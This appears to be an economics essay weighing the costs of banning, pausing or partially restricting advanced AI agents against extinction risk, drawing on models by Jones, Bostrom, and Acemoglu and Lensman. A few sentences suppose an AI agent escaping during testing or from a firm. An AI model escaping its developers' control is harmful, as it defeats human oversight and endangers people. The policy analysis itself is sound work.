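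In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not defend the paper's moral view as the correct one, only as one part of a fuller view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so concern for people alive now is not always a reason to speed up AI.

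### Future generations

Counting future people usually lowers the acceptable risk, because extinction would prevent all their lives. When Jones gives the future more weight by cutting the effective discount rate from 2 to 0.55 percent, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. In the comparison that assumes equal mortality with tools and agents, the same change lowers it from 4.0 to 1.8 percent. The acceptable risk approaches zero as the discount rate does.

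Lower mortality reverses this result. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises Jones's limit from 30 to 91 percent, mainly because he keeps the birth rate fixed, so the population grows faster for ever, and his planner counts every additional person. In another example, where the same number of people are born each year and life expectancy doubles, the population doubles only once and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50 percent. Neither figure would be a reason to prefer agents if tools extended lives by the same amount.

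The value of a larger population is controversial. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) tried several ways of valuing it, assuming AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. The acceptable risk was 52 percent when twice as many people counted as twice as good, but 8 percent under the most cautious formula.

Jones also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many would disagree, since survivors can rebuild and have children. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), also by Growiec and Prettner, makes the difference explicit. From one year to the next, the weight on social welfare changes by a factor of

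(1 − M) × (1 − m) × (1 + b)

where M is the chance of extinction, m is the ordinary death rate and b is the birth rate. Births can make up for ordinary deaths, but nobody is born after extinction. The same formula has an awkward consequence: anyone who expects extinction from some other cause should give the future less weight, and so has less reason to prevent extinction by AI.

Concern for future people can also justify greater sacrifices than most voters would accept. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that it implies reducing existential risk even if that takes extreme sacrifices from the present generation, which democratic governments can't demand. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

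Jones reaches a similar conclusion for AI. If AI brings a 1 percent risk of extinction within ten years, and people care only about themselves, the optimal safety spending in his baseline model is 15.8 percent of GDP a year. If they also care about one future generation the size of today's population, this rises to 29.5 percent. In the selfish case, the spending reduces the risk only from 1 to 0.67 percent, partly because he assumes that half of the risk would remain however much was spent. Over ten years, this spending would cost about 1.6 years of output, which is within RAND's range for the compensation that tools would need. An effective ban could therefore remove more risk for a similar cost, but safety spending would compare better if it reduced risk more than he assumes.

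### Who gets the gains

So far we have assumed that everyone's consumption rises by the same proportion. Suppose instead that agents raise the average 3.55-fold, but the whole gain goes to a tenth of the population, who become 26.5 times as rich, while the rest gain nothing. Everyone still faces the same risk of extinction. At γ = 2, average well-being rises from 6 to only 6.10, and the acceptable risk falls from 11 to 1.6 percent. The nine tenths who gain nothing should accept no extra risk at all. Taxes that spread the gains would therefore make the gamble both more reasonable and fairer.

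If the gains did reach everyone, poor people would have the most reason to accept the risk, as Jones notes. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a 22 percent risk for a 3.55-fold increase, while someone who consumes four times the average should accept only 2.6 percent. A ban may therefore be too strict for poor countries even if it suits rich ones.

In practice, a few company heads and political leaders may make the decision. Jones warns in the SIEPR article that AI entrepreneurs may tolerate more risk than the average person. Growiec and Prettner say the same of political leaders, and add that competition could push them to take the risk. These leaders would also receive an unusually large share of the gains, though everyone else would bear the same risk.

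## Would a temporary or partial restriction cost less?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban superintelligence permanently but only pause work on other advanced AI. A pause costs much less than a ban. If output grows by 4.6 percent a year with agents and 2.0 percent with tools, the median rates in RAND's simulations, a permanent ban leaves output 40 percent lower after 20 years and 63 percent lower after 40. A five-year pause leaves it 12 percent lower, and the gap stops widening once agents are in use. Governments could also reduce the cost by forbidding agents only in some industries.

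### What a year's delay costs

Sytsma estimates how much society would gain if agents took off a year sooner. He takes each simulated path of output in Agent World and moves it forward by one year, so that people get 2031's output in 2030. The gain in any year z is then the following year's output minus that year's own, and he adds up the discounted gains:

value = sum of (Y(z+1) − Y(z)) / (1 + r)^(z − 2025)

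The sum runs from the year before take-off to 2044. At a discount rate of 8 percent, the median is 60 percent of 2025 GDP, and the 5th to 95th percentile range is 20 to 380 percent. The median is 70 percent at a discount rate of 5 percent and 40 percent at 12 percent.

These figures also suggest how much a year's delay would cost, but they overstate it because moving the whole path forward also brings forward growth that would have happened without agents. If take-off comes in 2028, the formula gives 60 percent of GDP for an economy that grows by 4.6 percent a year, but it still gives 18 percent for an economy with no AI that grows by 1.8 percent. Agents therefore account for only about 40 of those 60 percentage points.

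Sytsma divides the median by twelve to get about 5 percent of GDP for each month of delay. At that rate, he calculates, a 24-month delay would cost 1.2 years of output. His most cautious planner would need the same amount as compensation for having no agents until 2045. A two-year delay can't cost as much as twenty years without agents, so the two figures aren't comparable. This is because the cautious planner gives little weight to the best runs, while the monthly figure ignores risk and includes ordinary growth.

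The table recalculates the cost from the two median growth rates, assuming that a delay only postpones the faster growth. The last column uses Charles Jones's valuation, in which avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about 1.2 years of output.

| Length of wait | Output lost by 2045, in years of 2025 output | Fall in extinction risk that would justify the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.4 | 0.3 percentage points |
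| 5 years | 1.5 | 1.3 percentage points |
| 20 years | 3.0 | 2.5 percentage points |

A one-year wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from 5 percent to 4.7 percent. The wait itself has to cause this reduction, for example by giving researchers time to make agents safer, because otherwise it only postpones the danger. If agents would bring growth as fast as in RAND's 95th percentile, a one-year wait would have to lower the risk by about 3 percentage points.

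### Future people and people alive now

These figures measure output but leave out the people who die while waiting and the people who might live later. Nick Bostrom analysed both groups in papers published 23 years apart and reached very different answers.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what would be lost by delaying the settlement of other stars, assuming humanity could eventually settle them. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. Bostrom still concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage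 point would make up for a delay of 10 million years, which is 1 percent of that time.

This result depends on counting potential people as much as existing ones and not discounting the future. If the future lasted only 1,000 years, the same percentage point would be worth a ten-year delay. If the discount rate were 3 percent and life during the delay counted for nothing, it would be worth a delay of about four months.

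Other dangers also limit how long to wait, even for someone who cares mainly about future people. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching AGI against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. Waiting another year makes sense as long as it would reduce the risk from AGI by more than the yearly risk from other causes. Suppose other causes bring a 0.1 percent risk each year, and the risk from AGI starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Humanity should then wait about 29 years, until the risk from AGI is slightly below 1 percent.

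In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. With an average of 40 years left, they face a 1 in 40 chance of death in each year of waiting, compared with 1 in 1,400 after a safe launch. If x is the risk that the launch kills everyone, the best time to launch is when

yearly fall in x = (1 − x)/40 − 1/1,400

The last term accounts for the year of ordinary life that people enjoy while they wait. For moderate risks, the right side is about 2 percentage points, so waiting is worthwhile only while it lowers the risk by more than that each year. If the risk x starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait 8 months. With the same risk and rate of safety progress, they should wait 29 years if future people count.

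| Yearly fall in risk, as a share of its current level | Starting risk of 5% | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Discounting lengthens many of the waits because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 8-month wait becomes 2.6 years. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

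Bostrom's case for haste is much weaker if narrow tools could slow ageing first. In his example, a treatment expected within five years cuts age-related decline by 90 percent, so a 50-year wait would carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years today. In one of his more detailed scenarios, with a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is 1.3 years at present death rates. It rises to 6.3 years if people already have a life expectancy of 1,400 years, and to 14.9 years if he also halves the discount rate to 1.5 percent.

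He has defended counting only existing people by pointing out that voters and governments usually care about even fewer people, since they give little weight to foreigners. That describes politics fairly, but it doesn't make future people less important.

### When to pause

Bostrom thinks the best time for a pause is after developers have built AGI but before they release it widely, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with safety work. He assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent for the next year and 5 percent for five years after that. Under these assumptions, if AGI is five years away and the risk today is 20 percent, the best pause lasts about nine months. If developers could also build AGI sooner, the best plan would be to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

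Confinement would put the pause earlier, before anyone has built the system researchers most need to study. But Bostrom's case for a later pause relies on rates of safety progress that he chose himself and nobody has measured. A finished system might also escape during testing, or its owner might refuse to pause when the profits from release are greatest.

The cost of a pause also depends on who imposes it. A company that is ahead can spend its lead on safety, and its pause ends by itself when competitors catch up, but current leads are only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but Bostrom fears that it could become permanent or push the work into military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the moratorium, AI could also advance dangerously fast once it ended. An international ban might avoid some of these problems, but he thinks it is the most likely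 to become permanent, because it would leave no country where development could continue. The expected cost of a temporary ban therefore depends partly on how likely it is to end.

### Starting where AI can do least harm

A government could let agents spread gradually instead of pausing them everywhere. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy where each sector chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that had adopted it couldn't give it up. Every year without a disaster makes society more confident that there won't be one.

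In their example, society initially puts the chance that the technology is harmful at 20 percent. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, the estimated chance has fallen to 8 percent, and after 40 years to 3 percent. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should adopt it when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1) × Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

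Q_N and Q_O are the sector's output with the new and old technology, and g_N and g_O are the rates at which the two technologies improve. μ is the current estimated probability that the new technology is harmful, λ is the yearly chance of a disaster if it is harmful, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Damage after a disaster is δ times the sector's output, and ρ is the discount rate. The left side is this year's gain from adopting the new technology, and the right side is the expected loss from getting stuck with it if it is harmful.

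In the safest sectors of the example, δ is 1, so the last term disappears. With μ at 20 percent, λ at 5 percent, η at one half, ρ at 4 percent and g_O at 2 percent, the right side is 0.25 × Q_O. These sectors should adopt AI immediately if it already makes them more than 25 percent more productive. In the most dangerous sectors, δ is 5, and no gain in productivity would justify adoption while μ is still 20 percent.

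Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so little benefit is lost by waiting at first. By their formula, if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, adoption should start after about 18 years in the safest sectors and reach all sectors after about 40. If it improves 1.8 points faster, adoption should start after about 9 years but take almost 60 to reach all sectors. Faster progress delays adoption in the dangerous sectors because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more widely.

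The 40- and 60-year figures are weak evidence for a long ban on agents. The model works only if the new technology grows more slowly than the 4 percent discount rate, and RAND's median for Agent World doesn't meet that condition. In the model, a disaster also harms only the sectors that use the technology, but an agent that escaped from an accounting firm could do damage anywhere.

Firms don't bear all the harm they cause, so they adopt the technology too early, and sometimes the most dangerous sectors adopt it first. A uniform tax would slow them down without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, even without sector-specific taxes, a government can improve on an unregulated market by letting low-damage sectors adopt the technology and temporarily barring the others.

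They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate no matter how few sectors use AI. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, disagrees. According to Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, he argues that if people can discover the harms only by using AI in the real world, society should adopt AI faster to find them sooner. This makes sense for harms that people can reverse, such as a hiring program that rejects good candidates, but not for extinction. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a compromise in which the regulator either allows immediate release or requires a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system.

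### Driverless cars and licensed industries

A law could also allow systems that are autonomous but narrow. A driverless car drives without a person's control, but its software can't write code or run a laboratory. Someone might hack a whole fleet and cause many deaths, but that would not threaten humanity's survival. Exempting such systems would therefore add little existential risk.

The gain from any one exemption is limited. If driving made up 3 percent of the economy's costs, then under the static formula with σ = 0.3, perfect driverless cars would raise output by only 1.3 percent, the same gain as from perfect research tools. Many such exemptions together could add much more, as narrow machines did after 1950.

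Allowing general agents in some industries but not others is riskier, and bottlenecks make the lost benefit harder to predict. Acemoglu and Lensman add up the output of all sectors, so in their model barring agents from one sector doesn't change the value of the rest. In a weak-link economy, the sectors without agents can hold back the others. The table applies the static formula, with σ = 0.3 and no movement of workers, to a law that bars agents from a tenth of the work they could do.

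| Share of the economy's costs that agents could take over | Gain in output with no restriction | Gain with a tenth of that work barred | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 19% | 17% | 87% |
| Two thirds | 60% | 48% | 80% |
| 95% | 261% | 129% | 49% |

While agents can do only office work, other bottlenecks already limit output, so barring agents from a few industries loses little of the gain. Once agents can do nearly everything, the barred industries become the main bottleneck, and the same restriction loses half the gain. If workers and equipment could move freely, the restriction would lose about four fifths. Larger restrictions lose much of the gain from the start, since barring agents from half of all office work keeps only 43 percent of it. Restrictions on research might lose even more, because in RAND's simulations agents added little to growth where they made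 up less than a quarter of researchers.

How much safety a partial restriction provides depends on the danger. Keeping agents out of power grids and weapons laboratories would make some accidents and attacks less likely. But if a single uncontrollable agent could cause a catastrophe, that agent could come from any industry where agents are legal, so the restriction would remove little of the risk.

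The industries with the strongest case for an exemption would also change over time. As agents made other work cheaper, more of the country's spending would go to the barred industries, and opening them to agents would become more valuable. Lawmakers might not notice this at first, because the loss could build up as slowly as in Jones and Tonetti's freeze on automation.
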